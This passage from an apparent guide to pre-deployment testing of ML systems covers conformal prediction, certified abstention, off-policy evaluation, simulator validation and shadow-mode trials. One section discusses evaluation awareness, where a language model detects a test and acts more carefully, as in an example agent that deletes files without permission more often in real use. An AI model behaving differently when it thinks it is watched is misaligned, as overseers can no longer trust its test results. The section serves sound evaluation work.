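2. Score each case by how poorly the model did on the true answer. For a classifier, the score can be 1 minus the probability it gave the correct class. For a predicted number, it can be the distance from the true value.
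3. Sort the scores and find the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of cases and α is the tolerated error rate. With 99 cases and an error rate of 10%, it is the 90th smallest.
4. For each new case, output every answer whose score is no higher than that one.

Suppose the 90th score is 0.85. The set then includes every answer the model gives a probability of at least 15%. If a symptom checker gives flu 60%, a cold 25% and COVID-19 10%, the set contains flu and a cold.

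The guarantee holds if old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely, as with cards from a shuffled pack. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. In 90 of those ranks it is no higher than the cutoff, so the set contains the true answer 90% of the time. This is true even for a bad model, but its sets will be large.

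A team might let the system act whenever the set contains a single answer and abstain otherwise. However, the 90% guarantee applies to all sets together, not to single-answer sets alone. If half of the sets have one answer and 84% of those contain the correct answer, compared with 96% of the rest, the overall figure is still 90%.

### Weighted conformal prediction

Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer. Tibshirani and colleagues tested coverage under covariate shift, using 1,503 measurements of the noise made by sections of aircraft wing. They used five inputs to predict a range of noise values for each case, aiming for 90% coverage. In each of 5,000 repetitions, they also built a test set that shifted the distribution of two inputs, with more cases at low sound frequencies and more with a large displacement thickness, a measure of the layer of slowed air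 along the wing's surface.

| | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| Ordinary method, no shift | 90.2% |
| Ordinary method, shifted inputs | 82.2% |
| Weighted method, true weights | 90.8% |
| Weighted method, estimated weights | 91.0% |

The weighted method changes step 3 by giving each held-out score the weight of its case and setting the cutoff where the scores below it hold 90% of the total weight. The total includes the new case, which gets an infinitely bad score. If the new case has more than 10% of the total weight, the cutoff becomes infinite and the range includes every possible value. This is a useful warning that the held-out data contain too few cases like the new one.

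Coverage varied more between repetitions with weights than without, because weighting reduced the effective sample size. The weights were also fairly easy to estimate with only five inputs. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) stresses that the weights must be known exactly or approximated well, which is much harder for images or text. Even in the wing data, one of the two estimation methods sometimes gave a case a probability of 1 of being new, which implies an infinite weight, so the team had to cap the estimated probabilities.

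*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that the standard weighted method also assumes the new setting does not depend on the model's training data. That assumption can fail in closed-loop use, because the model's choices help determine which cases it encounters. Researchers have derived a version for one step of this feedback, but a driving policy makes thousands of choices in a row.

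### Adaptive conformal prediction

If the true answer becomes known soon after each prediction, a system can adjust as it goes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed error rate with a working level that changes after every case:

new level = old level + step × (target − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the set left out the true answer and 0 otherwise. At a target of 10% and a step of 0.05, a miss moves the working level from 0.10 to 0.055, and a hit moves it to 0.105. A lower level produces larger sets. Nine hits cancel out one miss, so the level settles where the system misses 10% of the time.

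Gibbs and Candès proved that the long-run miss rate approaches the target no matter how the data change. With these settings, the miss rate over T cases is within 19 / T of the target, which is 1.9 percentage points after 1,000 cases. A smaller step makes the sets steadier but the correction slower. At 0.005, the step they used in their experiments, the miss rate after 1,000 cases is guaranteed only to be within 18 points of the target.

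They tried the method on the daily volatility of share prices. During the 2008 financial crisis, ordinary conformal prediction missed far too often for the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive version's coverage stayed about as close to 90% as chance would allow. They chose four of 12 stocks to illustrate the difference because the ordinary method had clearly failed on them, and they report that the adaptive version did well on all 12. But they measured coverage over two-year windows, so the average could hide a very bad month.

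*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that the adaptive guarantee is weaker than the ordinary one because it covers only the average over the whole stream of cases. The method can meet this guarantee with uninformative sets, because once the working level falls below zero, the set includes every answer and cannot miss. A system that listed every possible diagnosis for nine patients and none for the tenth would have exactly 90% coverage. Testers should therefore track the size of the sets along with the miss rate.

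### Why average coverage doesn't protect one patient or one junction

An average coverage of 90%, like an average calibration error, can hide a group for which the system usually fails. Suppose a car predicts a set of possible paths for other vehicles at each of 1,000 junctions. If the sets contain the true path at 92.6% of the 950 ordinary junctions and at 40% of the 50 difficult ones, the average coverage is 90%, but it is only 40% for someone who crosses a difficult junction every morning.

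Errors can also cluster in time. With a step of 0.005, an adaptive system that starts at a working level of 0.10 could miss 23 times in a row before its prediction sets grew to include every possible outcome. If the misses come during one snowstorm, hundreds of correct predictions on dry days will restore the average but won't undo any harm the misses caused during the storm.

The ordinary guarantee is also an average over possible sets of held-out cases. With 99 held-out cases, the true coverage of the system a team releases typically differs from 90% by about 3 points.

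Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that any method that guarantees coverage for each individual input, whatever the data look like, must produce ranges that are infinitely long on average for nearly every input. Testers can instead ask for coverage within groups that they name in advance, such as each type of junction or each ward. This means running the procedure separately for each group, so every group needs its own labelled cases.

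### Certifying that a system knows when to abstain

A system that abstains needs a guarantee for the cases it answers. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how much data such a guarantee requires and what happens to it after a shift. Their system answers only when a confidence score reaches a threshold. Precision is the share of its answers that are right, and answer rate is the share of cases it answers.

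To certify a precision of at least 90%, testers take a fresh labelled sample and count the errors among the cases the system answers, which are those above a confidence threshold. The threshold passes if a system that was wrong 10% of the time would be unlikely to make so few errors. Testers then try lower thresholds in order, stop at the first failure, and keep the last one that passed. If no threshold passes for a group of cases, the system answers none of them automatically. Testers have to fix the confidence score, the groups and the order of the thresholds before anyone looks at the sample.

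For one group and 95% confidence, 29 answered cases without an error are enough. But a system that is wrong 5% of the time will usually make an error somewhere in 29 cases, so the team also needs a reasonable chance of passing:

| Groups to certify together | True error rate among answers | Answered cases needed per group for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
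| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

Testing more groups requires more labels per group because each extra test is another chance to certify a bad system by luck. The number needed rises far more when the true error rate is close to the limit. A team with a few hundred labels per group should therefore improve the model or choose a more modest target before running the test.

Priye and colleagues applied the procedure to four kinds of system. These are the answer rates they could certify, with all cases in one group and with every category certified separately:

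| System and overall accuracy | 80% precision: one group / separate | 90% precision: one group / separate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model choosing a software tool (83%) | 79% / 41% | 17% / 9% |
| Filter that blocks toxic comments (89%) | 100% / 91% | 97% / 85% |
| Classifier of skin lesions (86%) | 100% / 72% | 52% / 46% |
| Film recommender (76%) | 65% / 47% | 32% / 4% |

The language model chose correctly 83% of the time, but with a 90% target it could act on only about one request in six. Each row of the table describes a single trained model on a benchmark. The first row covers individual tool calls, so an agent that makes many calls in sequence would need a separate test.

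Merging groups gives each test more labels, but it can join requests that users would want kept apart. When Priye and colleagues forbade merging across the 18 scenarios in a dataset of digital assistant requests, the certified answer rate fell by 17 to 25 percentage points. On average, fewer than six of the scenarios then had any certified answers. A system with a high overall answer rate can therefore leave whole categories of users with no automatic service.

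### What happened to the certificates after a shift

CLINC150, another dataset of assistant requests, includes some out-of-scope requests, which match none of the tasks the assistant can do. Priye and colleagues used five trained models, with 30 random splits of the data for each. They certified a precision of 90% and then changed the requests.

| Change after certification | Response | Precision | Answer rate |
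|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope requests rise to 30% | Keep the old threshold | 0.753 | not given |
| The same | Reweight with the exact frequencies | 0.935 | 0.455 |
| The same | Reweight with estimated frequencies | 0.867 | 0.687 |
| 5% change in the input-outcome relation | Certify again with fresh labels | 0.913 | 0.517 |
| 10% change in the input-outcome relation | Certify again with fresh labels | none passed | 0 |

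When out-of-scope requests reached 30%, a quarter of the system's answers were wrong, although it was certified for 90% precision. Reweighting restored the precision when the researchers used the true frequencies, which a real team would rarely know. With estimated frequencies, the system missed the target. It gave about 230 more answers per 1,000 requests than with the true frequencies, and roughly 60 of those were wrong.

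For the last two rows, the researchers kept the requests the same but turned some confident, correct answers into errors, as if the right response to those requests had changed. Reweighting cannot correct for this because it compares how common each kind of input is before and after the change, and here the inputs had not changed. After a 5% change, fresh labels made it possible to meet the target again while answering about half the requests. After a 10% change, no threshold passed in any repetition, which is unsurprising because about a tenth of the most confident answers were wrong and the target allows at most a tenth.

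Monitoring gave little protection in the meantime. A monitor that labelled 5% of requests caught only 11.3% of a 2.5% change within 2,000 probes. Priye and colleagues don't define the 11.3%, but it probably means that the monitor raised an alarm in about one repetition in nine. Either way, the system would usually have kept answering under a certificate that no longer applied.

These were artificial changes to one dataset, so the exact figures won't transfer to other systems. But as a matter of logic, reweighting would fail in any system when only the relation between inputs and outcomes changes.

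### Setting the threshold from costs

A precision target of 90% is arbitrary unless someone has compared the cost of an error with the cost of a human review. Let p be the calibrated probability that the system's answer is right, C the cost of an error and R the cost of a review. Answering has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. If reviewers always get the case right, the system should answer when that is less than R, which means when

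p > 1 − R / C

If a wrong reply costs C = $100 and a review costs R = $5, the confidence threshold for replying without review is 95%. If reviewers are wrong a fraction h of the time, the expected cost of a review rises to R + hC, and the threshold becomes 1 − h − R / C. With h at 2%, it drops to 93%.

R, the loss assigned to review, should include the effects of any delay. A clinic can usually leave a message unanswered for an hour, but a car in moving traffic can't wait for someone to answer a question. It has to slow down or stop, and R should include the risks of doing so.

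For very serious errors, the formula gives a confidence threshold that is hard to verify. If an error costs $10,000 and a review costs $5, the threshold is 99.95%. By the rule of three, the team would need about 6,000 answered cases without an error to show that the system is that reliable. Until the team has them, people should review every case.

### Why reviewers' capacity belongs in the calculation

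The formula assumes that a reviewer is always available. Suppose a service receives 1,000 messages a day. The system is 99% confident on 600 of them, 90% on 250 and 70% on 150, and these figures are accurate. If it answered everything, it would make 6 + 25 + 45 = 76 errors. With the costs above and reviewers who make no mistakes, the threshold is 95%, so 400 messages a day should go to reviewers, but the service has enough staff to review only 150.

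| | Reviews per day | Expected errors | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviews | 0 | 76 | $7,600 |
| Threshold 95%, enough reviewers | 400 | 6 | $2,600 |
| Threshold 95%, staff check 150 of the 400 in order of arrival and the rest go out unchecked | 150 | about 50 | about $5,700 |
| Threshold 80%, staff check all 150 below it | 150 | 31 | $3,850 |

With limited staff, lowering the threshold to 80% saves almost $1,900 a day, because reviewers spend their time on the messages most likely to be wrong. With enough staff to review all 250 messages at 90% confidence as well, the savings would grow by another $1,250 a day, because each of those reviews costs $5 and prevents an expected $10 of errors.

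Review capacity matters most after a shift, because a system that responds correctly to the shift will abstain more often. With exact reweighting, Priye and colleagues' system handed over 545 of every 1,000 requests for review. A service that could review only 150 of those would have to leave the other 395 waiting or send out answers that had failed the threshold.

A stage gate for a system that abstains should set a minimum precision for the cases the system answers and a maximum number of cases it may hand to human reviewers per day. The team should check the daily maximum against its busiest and least typical days, since planning for an average day will leave it with too few reviewers.

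## Replaying records and simulating before anything runs live

A team can correct a system's confidence and set its rules for abstaining without knowing how its decisions would turn out. To estimate those outcomes, the team can use records of past decisions or a simulator. Neither method puts anyone at risk from the system's mistakes, but both can give precise figures that are badly wrong.

### Estimating a new policy from old records

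Off-policy evaluation uses records of an old policy's decisions to estimate how a new policy would have done. Suppose doctors gave a drug to 300 of 900 similar patients, and 210 of the 300 recovered. Of the 600 patients who went without it, 300 recovered. A new policy would give the drug to two patients in three instead of one in three. Treated patients would be twice as common and untreated patients half as common, so each treated record gets a weight of 2 and each untreated record a weight of 0.5:

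(2 × 210 + 0.5 × 300) / 900 = 63%

The doctors' own recovery rate was 57%. This is importance weighting, the same idea as reweighting old cases after a covariate shift. When a record contains several decisions, its weight is the product of the ratios at each step:

w = Π_t π_new(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that a policy takes action a in situation s. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, write the probability of a whole record as a product of terms for the policy's choices and terms for the environment's responses. The environment responds to a given action the same way whichever policy chose it, so its terms cancel in the ratio. Testers therefore don't need a model of how the disease progresses.

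Reweighting old records works only if the old policy sometimes took the new policy's actions. If doctors never gave the drug to patients with kidney failure, no record shows what it would do to them, and calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. Software that always makes the same choice in the same situation leaves records that are useless for judging any other choice. Developers can avoid this by having the software occasionally pick at random among actions they consider acceptable, and by logging the probability of each pick. For doctors, testers have to estimate the probabilities from the records, and the estimates will be wrong if the doctors acted on something nobody wrote down, such as how ill a patient looked.

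### Why 10,000 records can be worth three

When the weights average 1, the effective sample size is the number of records divided by the mean squared weight. In the drug example, the mean squared weight is 1/3 × 2² + 2/3 × 0.5² = 1.5, so 10,000 records give an effective sample size of about 6,700. If a treatment involves a series of independent decisions like this one, each decision multiplies the mean squared weight by 1.5.

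| Decisions per record | Mean squared weight | What 10,000 records are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 6,667 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 1,317 |
| 10 | 58 | 173 |
| 20 | 3,325 | 3 |

Over 20 decisions, the new policy would give the drug at least 13 times for about two patients in three. Under the old policy, only about 37 patients in 10,000 received it that often. The estimate depends mostly on those few patients, and the records with the largest weights are so rare that a sample may contain none. Testers should check that the weights average about 1, because an average far below that means the most informative records are missing.

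The doubly robust estimator reduces the problem by adding a model that predicts the outcome of each action. It starts with the model's prediction for the new policy and uses the weights only to correct the model's errors. For a single decision,

estimate = average of [ predicted outcome under the new policy + w × (actual outcome − predicted outcome) ]

Suppose the model predicts that 60% of patients recover with the drug and 50% without it. Its prediction for the new policy is 56.7%. In the records, treated patients recovered 10 percentage points more often than predicted. They make up a third of the records and each has a weight of 2, so the correction is 6.7 points and the estimate is again 63%.

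The estimator is called doubly robust because it is correct on average if either the model or the weights are right. A good model also leaves only small errors for the weights to magnify. But the weights still grow over many steps, and the model has to extrapolate wherever the old policy never tried the new policy's actions, so the estimator can't make up for missing evidence.

### The AI Clinician

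The best-known medical example is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the system learned from 17,083 intensive-care patients. The developers divided each stay into four-hour blocks and sorted the patient's condition in each block into one of 750 states. The system suggests a dose for each state.

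IEEE Spectrum's *“AI Clinician” Makes Treatment Plans for Patients With Sepsis* reports that the team had the AI Clinician recommend treatments for another 79,000 cases, all from records. Imperial College London announced in *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* that the system's decisions matched or improved on the doctors' 98% of the time. The system had not treated anyone, so this claim depended entirely on off-policy evaluation.

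Gottesman and colleagues warned in the same year that evaluations of learned treatment policies, including policies for sepsis, could mislead in several ways, one of which is the variance just described. Suppose doctors had a 50% chance of choosing the recommended doses in each four-hour block. Over three days, or 18 blocks, the chance that a patient received the recommended doses throughout is 1 in 262,144, so we would expect 0.3 complete matches among 79,000 patients. The real figures will differ, but when a policy recommends one dose at every step, the number of patients whose treatment fully matches it falls quickly as the number of steps grows.

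Another is the way developers summarise a patient's history. Two patients assigned to the same one of 750 states may differ in ways that the doctors could see but the state does not capture. The AI Clinician's developers also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given the doses the system would have recommended. Because of these hidden differences, that could happen even if the dose made no difference. Suppose 100 mildly ill patients all get a low dose and 5 die. Of 100 severely ill patients, 80 get a high dose and 20 a low one, and 40% die on either dose. A policy of always giving the low dose matches the doctors' choice for 120 patients, of whom 11% die, while 40% of the other 80 die. The policy looks better only because the patients who got low doses were less ill on average.

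The developers later planned tests with current patients. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment and examined the system against them. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1* (2022) is the protocol for a "passive evaluation" in working hospitals. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a plan to run the system in two National Health Service trusts without showing its results to the clinicians on duty. Off-duty clinicians saw batches of the data instead.

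A second study, XP2, was meant to put the system at the bedside in four intensive care units. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* still lists the study as not yet enrolling, with an estimated enrolment of 64 doctors and patients combined, and describes it as preparation for a large randomised trial. AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2* lists the status as unknown, with a planned finish in June 2023 and no update since February 2023. Neither study appears to have published results.

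Eight years after the first claims, there is no public evidence that the AI Clinician helps or harms patients. Other learned sepsis policies have also been hard to evaluate. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, called evaluation a severe challenge for such policies and proposed another off-policy method. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, judge that most evidence on learned fluid strategies is still retrospective and useful mainly for forming hypotheses. Off-policy results are useful for deciding whether to run a silent trial or stop before spending money on one.

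### Closeness to an expert's path

Developers of driving policies usually skip the weighting and measure how far the policy's choices are from an expert's on recorded drives. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) argue in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* that this distance predicts driving performance poorly, partly because small errors can build up once the policy controls the car.

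Recorded driving is nearly always uneventful, so a low average error can hide dangerous mistakes. Suppose policy A is 10 cm from the expert's path in each of 1,000 frames, while policy B is 5 cm away in 990 of them and 3 metres away in the ten where a pedestrian steps out. Policy B is far more dangerous, even though its average error is lower, at about 8 cm.

The remaining reason is that distance from the expert's path doesn't measure danger. If the expert stays in lane, merging left and merging right can be equally far from that path, even when a lorry on the left makes merging left more dangerous.

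Aich and colleagues measured the effect with 82 variants of a driving policy in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Each variant drove 36 routes averaging 1.5 km. Its driving score was the share of each route it completed, reduced by penalties for collisions and other violations. The team then correlated these scores with several measures computed from recordings.

| Measure from recordings | Correlation with driving score | Variation it explains |
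|---|---|---|
| How often steering falls in a different class from the expert's (left, straight or right) | 0.22 | 5% |
| How often the steering error exceeds a tenth of the expert's steering angle | 0.56 | 31% |
| Best existing measure | about 0.61 | 37% |
| Error weighted by the policy's uncertainty | 0.69 | 48% |
| The same, with uncertainty from an ensemble | 0.80 | 64% |

Earlier researchers designed the first two measures to predict closed-loop success and tested them in a simpler simulated town, without counting collisions. Aich and colleagues' own measure gives more weight to errors in frames where the policy is uncertain. They estimate uncertainty by running the network several times, with different parts switched off at random, and measuring how much its outputs vary. This makes rare, difficult frames count for more, but the measure will miss any dangerous frame on which the policy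 is confidently wrong.

Even a correlation of 0.80 may be optimistic for a team choosing between two good policies. The 82 variants included partly trained networks and networks with up to 30% of their units switched off, and a wide range of quality makes a high correlation easier to reach. On small remote-controlled vehicles, the measure beat the alternatives in staged scenes with traffic lights and crossing toys, but the plain average error predicted the driving score better on longer outdoor routes.

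### Pseudo-simulation

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, found a way to test recovery from mistakes without a full simulation. Their method, released as the benchmark NAVSIM v2, has these steps:

1. The policy sees a real recorded scene and plans four seconds of driving. A simple overhead simulation carries out the plan, with other vehicles reacting, and scores it for collisions, leaving the road, progress and comfort.
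2. Before any policy is tested, the developers have rendered camera views from places the car might plausibly have reached by then, up to 2 metres to either side of where the human driver ended up and at various distances along the road. The policy plans another four seconds from each.
3. The scores from these views are averaged, with the most weight on views close to where the policy's own first plan ended.
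4. The final score is the first-stage score multiplied by this average.

A policy that drifts left therefore gets most of its second score from views to the left, where it must show it can recover. Since all the views exist in advance, a computer can process them in parallel.

Cao and colleagues compared the method with closed-loop simulation for 83 planners, 37 based on rules and 46 learned. Its scores had a correlation of 0.89 with the closed-loop scores, compared with 0.83 for the best single-stage test, which raised the share of variation explained from about 70% to 80%. Average distance from the human's path had almost no correlation with the closed-loop score. The method ran the planner an average of 13 times per scenario, compared with 80 times for eight seconds of closed-loop simulation. Rendering takes another one to two hours of computing per scene, but developers only need to do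 it once to test any number of policies.

The method predicts a closed-loop score that also comes from a simulator. The planners in that comparison had access to the exact positions of surrounding objects, so the correlation provides little evidence about the rendered images. Cao and colleagues tested those images separately with a camera-based planner, which scored 62.3 on real images, 61.0 on rendered versions of the same views, and 44.2 on the displaced views. Rendering lowered the score by only 1.3 points, and most of the drop came from placing the planner where the human driver had not been. The researchers do not claim that the scores predict performance on real roads.

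### Checking a simulator against reality

Before trusting a simulator, testers have to compare it with real runs on the quantities that matter for the safety claim. They reproduce the same situations in both, including some close to failure, and decide beforehand how large a difference they will tolerate. If a simulator is accurate about where a car ends up but wrong about the forces on its tyres, it can be good evidence only for claims that don't depend on those forces.

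It also helps to replace one part of the simulation at a time. Beck, Huff and Chakraborty (2024), in *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety*, put a Toyota RAV4 on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car's wheels turn while it stays in place. They fed its driving software images from CARLA and used the car's measured speed and steering to update its position in the virtual world. Running the same scenes with CARLA's own vehicle physics shows how much the simulated car's response differs from the real car's. Replaying a fixed path in rain, glare or darkness isolates the effect of those conditions on perception, because the car's position no longer depends on what the software detects.

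### A stunt controller outside its training conditions

A J-turn is a manoeuvre in which a car reverses at speed, spins through 180 degrees and drives away forwards. A learned controller called G-Maneuver had a reported success rate of 90.11%, measured on dry asphalt from a single starting condition. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) ran the controller through 1,152 simulated trials in CARLA, and it passed 16.9%.

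To pass, the car had to turn 180 degrees, give or take 10, and stop spinning and sliding before the controller handed back control. The controller's training had rewarded only reaching the final heading and avoiding collisions and jerky movement. The stricter test explains little of the fall, since only 18.7% of trials would have passed on heading alone.

However, the comparison between 90% and 17% exaggerates how fragile the controller is. Besides weather and starting conditions, the trials varied two of the controller's own settings, the reverse speed at which it starts to steer and the heading at which it starts to counter-steer. Six of the 12 combinations of these settings never passed, and the controller would presumably not choose them in normal use. The best combination passed 56% of its 96 trials. A quarter of those trials began half a second after the simulator had placed the car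 on the road, probably before its suspension had settled, and all of them failed. It passed 75% of the rest.

The trials also covered only 192 distinct conditions, with six near-repeats of each, because time of day and how long the simulation ran after the manoeuvre made almost no difference, as the team had expected. Fog had the lowest pass rate of any weather, at 4.9%, but the car was already rolling at the start of those trials, so fog may not be the cause. The results do show that the controller depends heavily on its starting state and on the timing of its switches, which its original test could not reveal.

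The choice of pass criterion also mattered. The simulator software's built-in score allowed an error of 25 degrees and kept measuring after the controller had finished. The best combination of settings by that score had a 54% success rate. It never passed under the stricter criterion, because the car stopped turning at around 158 degrees and coasted the rest of the way.

Chandra Shekar and colleagues then performed two J-turns with a real Mini Cooper in a parking lot, at a low speed where the simulator had predicted the car could turn safely.

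| | First real run | Second real run | Average of simulated passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading change | 179.3° | 170.7° | 181.6° |
| Peak sideways acceleration (m/s²) | 1.55 | 4.88 | 17.03 |
| Peak roll of the body | 2.63° | 1.94° | 0.25° |

The car's heading changes are similar in the simulated and real runs, but the forces differ. The simulated runs were faster, which accounts for some of the difference in acceleration. The higher speed can't explain why the simulated car leaned about a tenth as much while accelerating sideways several times as hard, or why the simulated forces exceeded anything tyres can produce on asphalt. The team suspects that the simulated suspension is too stiff.

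This also weakens the 16.9% figure, because tyre forces determine whether a car completes the turn. In the simulator, the controller passed slightly more often in rain than on dry roads, a result that needs confirming on a real wet surface. Two successful runs in a zone chosen for safety cannot show whether the simulator correctly predicts where the controller fails.

### Sampling rare dangers more often

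Even an accurate simulator wastes most of its time on ordinary driving. Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously in 1 of every 10,000 simulated trips, and the policy crashes in 2% of those. A million trips would then produce about two crashes, too few for a useful estimate of the crash rate.

Testers can instead make the dangerous cut-in happen in 1 trip out of 10. That is 1,000 times its natural frequency, so each resulting crash gets a weight of 1/1,000. In 10,000 trips there would be about 1,000 cut-ins and 20 crashes:

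20 × (1/1,000) / 10,000 = 2 per million

Ordinary sampling would need 10 million trips to produce as many crashes. This method also uses importance weighting, but here the testers choose how the data are sampled, so they can concentrate the runs on the most informative cases.

Danger usually comes from several vehicles acting over several seconds, in too many combinations to list by hand. Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the surrounding vehicles to create dangerous situations. They removed uneventful moments from the training data so the vehicles learned only from critical ones, and reported that testing became 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. Calculating the weights still requires knowing how often real drivers behave in each way. If dangerous cut-ins are three times as common on real roads as testers assume,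 the true crash rate in the example is three times the estimate. The weights also can't correct for a danger that the simulator never produces, such as a mattress falling from a van.

Testers who want to find failures but don't need to know how often they occur can search without weights. Chandra Shekar and colleagues replayed their results to see how well an adaptive search would have done. The search tries the extreme values of each condition, narrows in wherever a pass and a failure lie on the same line, probes the middle, and then explores around every pass. With 631 trials, it found 181 of the 195 passes but missed two small groups of them. A similar search for failures could also miss a small group.

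### When a language model recognises the test

Unlike a car, a language model may behave differently when its input looks like a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Invented company names, folders with only three files and conveniently placed temptations can all reveal that the input is a test.

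Test results will be wrong if the model recognises the test and acts more carefully because of it, though recognition alone doesn't make them wrong. Suppose an agent deletes files without permission in 2% of real tasks and in 0.1% of tasks it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests, testers will measure a rate of 0.48%, about a quarter of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind will make the estimate more precise but won't correct this error.

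Testers can make evaluations more realistic by replaying real user traffic. They take a random sample of recent conversations, remove personal details, cut each one off before the old model's last reply, and have the new model write that reply instead. They then score both replies in the same way. OpenAI described tests of this kind in December 2025, calling them production evaluations. Because the inputs are real and include requests at roughly the rate users make them, the results can be used to forecast how the next release will behave.

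The method scores one reply at a time. The user's next recorded message was a response to the old model, so testers can't continue the conversation without simulating the user. Agents are even harder to test this way, because a new model may call a tool the old one never used, or send the same tool a different request, and the records then contain no answer. Testers have to simulate the tool, and a careless simulation can again make the test distinguishable from real use. The sample also leaves out new kinds of user and any feature that launches with the new model.

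Replay also can't rule out very rare harms. If 100,000 replayed conversations contain no serious failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 per 100,000 on the failure rate. For a service with 10 million conversations a day, that could still mean up to 300 serious failures daily. Testers should use replay to measure common behaviour and build separate tests for rare, dangerous behaviour. They should also check how often the model can distinguish each set from real traffic, and trust good results less when it usually can.

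## Running in shadow mode

Shadow mode uses live inputs, whereas replay uses inputs that have already been stored, cleaned and sorted. Testers can therefore find out, before anyone acts on the system's outputs, whether it still works when data arrive late, incomplete or in a different format.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the version. This includes the model, the code that prepares its inputs, and the alert threshold. If developers change any of them, the count of test cases starts again.
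2. Connect the system to the live data feed it will use after release, with the same events triggering each prediction.
3. Block its outputs by sending them to a store that the people in charge can't open. For a language-model agent, also block every tool call that would change something, such as a refund or an email.
4. Save each prediction with its time and the exact inputs the system had at that moment.
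5. Have people who can't see the predictions establish the outcomes.
6. Analyse the cases in which the system and the person or system in charge disagreed.
7. Apply the stage gate.

The timestamps matter because archives can make data look available earlier than they were. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, point out that vital signs often have two timestamps, one for when they were measured and one for when they were entered into the record. If a nurse takes a temperature at 8:00 and enters it at 9:30, a live prediction at 8:30 can't use it, but a replay that sorts records by measurement time would include it.

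Reviewers can tell which of two decision-makers is more accurate by checking only the cases where they disagree, but not how accurate either one is. Suppose a nurse and a system in shadow mode each mark 1,000 patients as urgent or not urgent, and they disagree on 80. Reviewers find that the system was right in 50 of those cases and the nurse in 30. The system made 20 fewer errors overall, because when the two agree, they are either both right or both wrong. To estimate the error rates, the reviewers also need to check a random sample of the 920 agreements. If 3% of the sample is wrong, the two share about 28 errors, which gives error rates of about 5.8% for the system and 7.8% for the nurse.

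As with replayed conversations, testers can score an agent only up to the first step where its choice differs from the person's, because everything after that follows from what the person did.

### How long to run it

How long a silent run must last depends mainly on how often the events the system is meant to catch occur. Estimating a sensitivity of about 85% to within 5 percentage points takes about 196 events, by the same formula that sets the number of labels for an audit of confidence. The number of cases needed is 196 divided by the frequency of the event. The last column assumes a ward like the one in Toronto, with 4,000 admissions a year.

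| Frequency of the event | Cases needed | Time on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2,450 | 7 months |
| 3% | 6,533 | 20 months |
| 1% | 19,600 | 4.9 years |

Few teams will wait almost five years. They can pool cases from several hospitals, if the system works similarly in each, or accept a wider margin of error. A margin of 10 percentage points requires only 49 events, or 4,900 cases if events occur in 1% of them.

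Yan and colleagues note that the length of the run also depends on the time between a prediction and its outcome. A model that predicts death within six months needs another six months after its last prediction. Repeated predictions for one patient don't shorten the run, because a system that scores a patient every 15 minutes produces 96 scores a day about the same person. A busy hospital may also collect enough events in one winter month without learning how the model performs in summer.

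### The kidney model that flagged everyone

Some infants are born with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. It goes away in many of them, but others need surgery, and finding out which ones do can involve years of scans and some painful tests. Researchers at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto trained a model to identify the obstructed kidneys from ultrasound images. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes what happened when they ran it on new patients.

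A model for identifying obstructed kidneys from scans had an AUC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data, meaning it ranked an obstructed kidney above an unobstructed one 90% of the time. From August to December 2020, a research team ran it on 523 kidney scans from 150 children without showing its predictions to the children's clinicians. Its AUC on these scans was 0.50, the same as guessing.

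| | AUC | Obstructed kidneys caught | Other kidneys correctly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Same scans, with age and side added to the model | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Same scans, with age and side added and images saved as JPEG files | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

The team had set the threshold to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys. In the first silent trial, the model flagged every kidney, so it caught all the obstructed ones. It would have passed a stage gate that required only 90% sensitivity.

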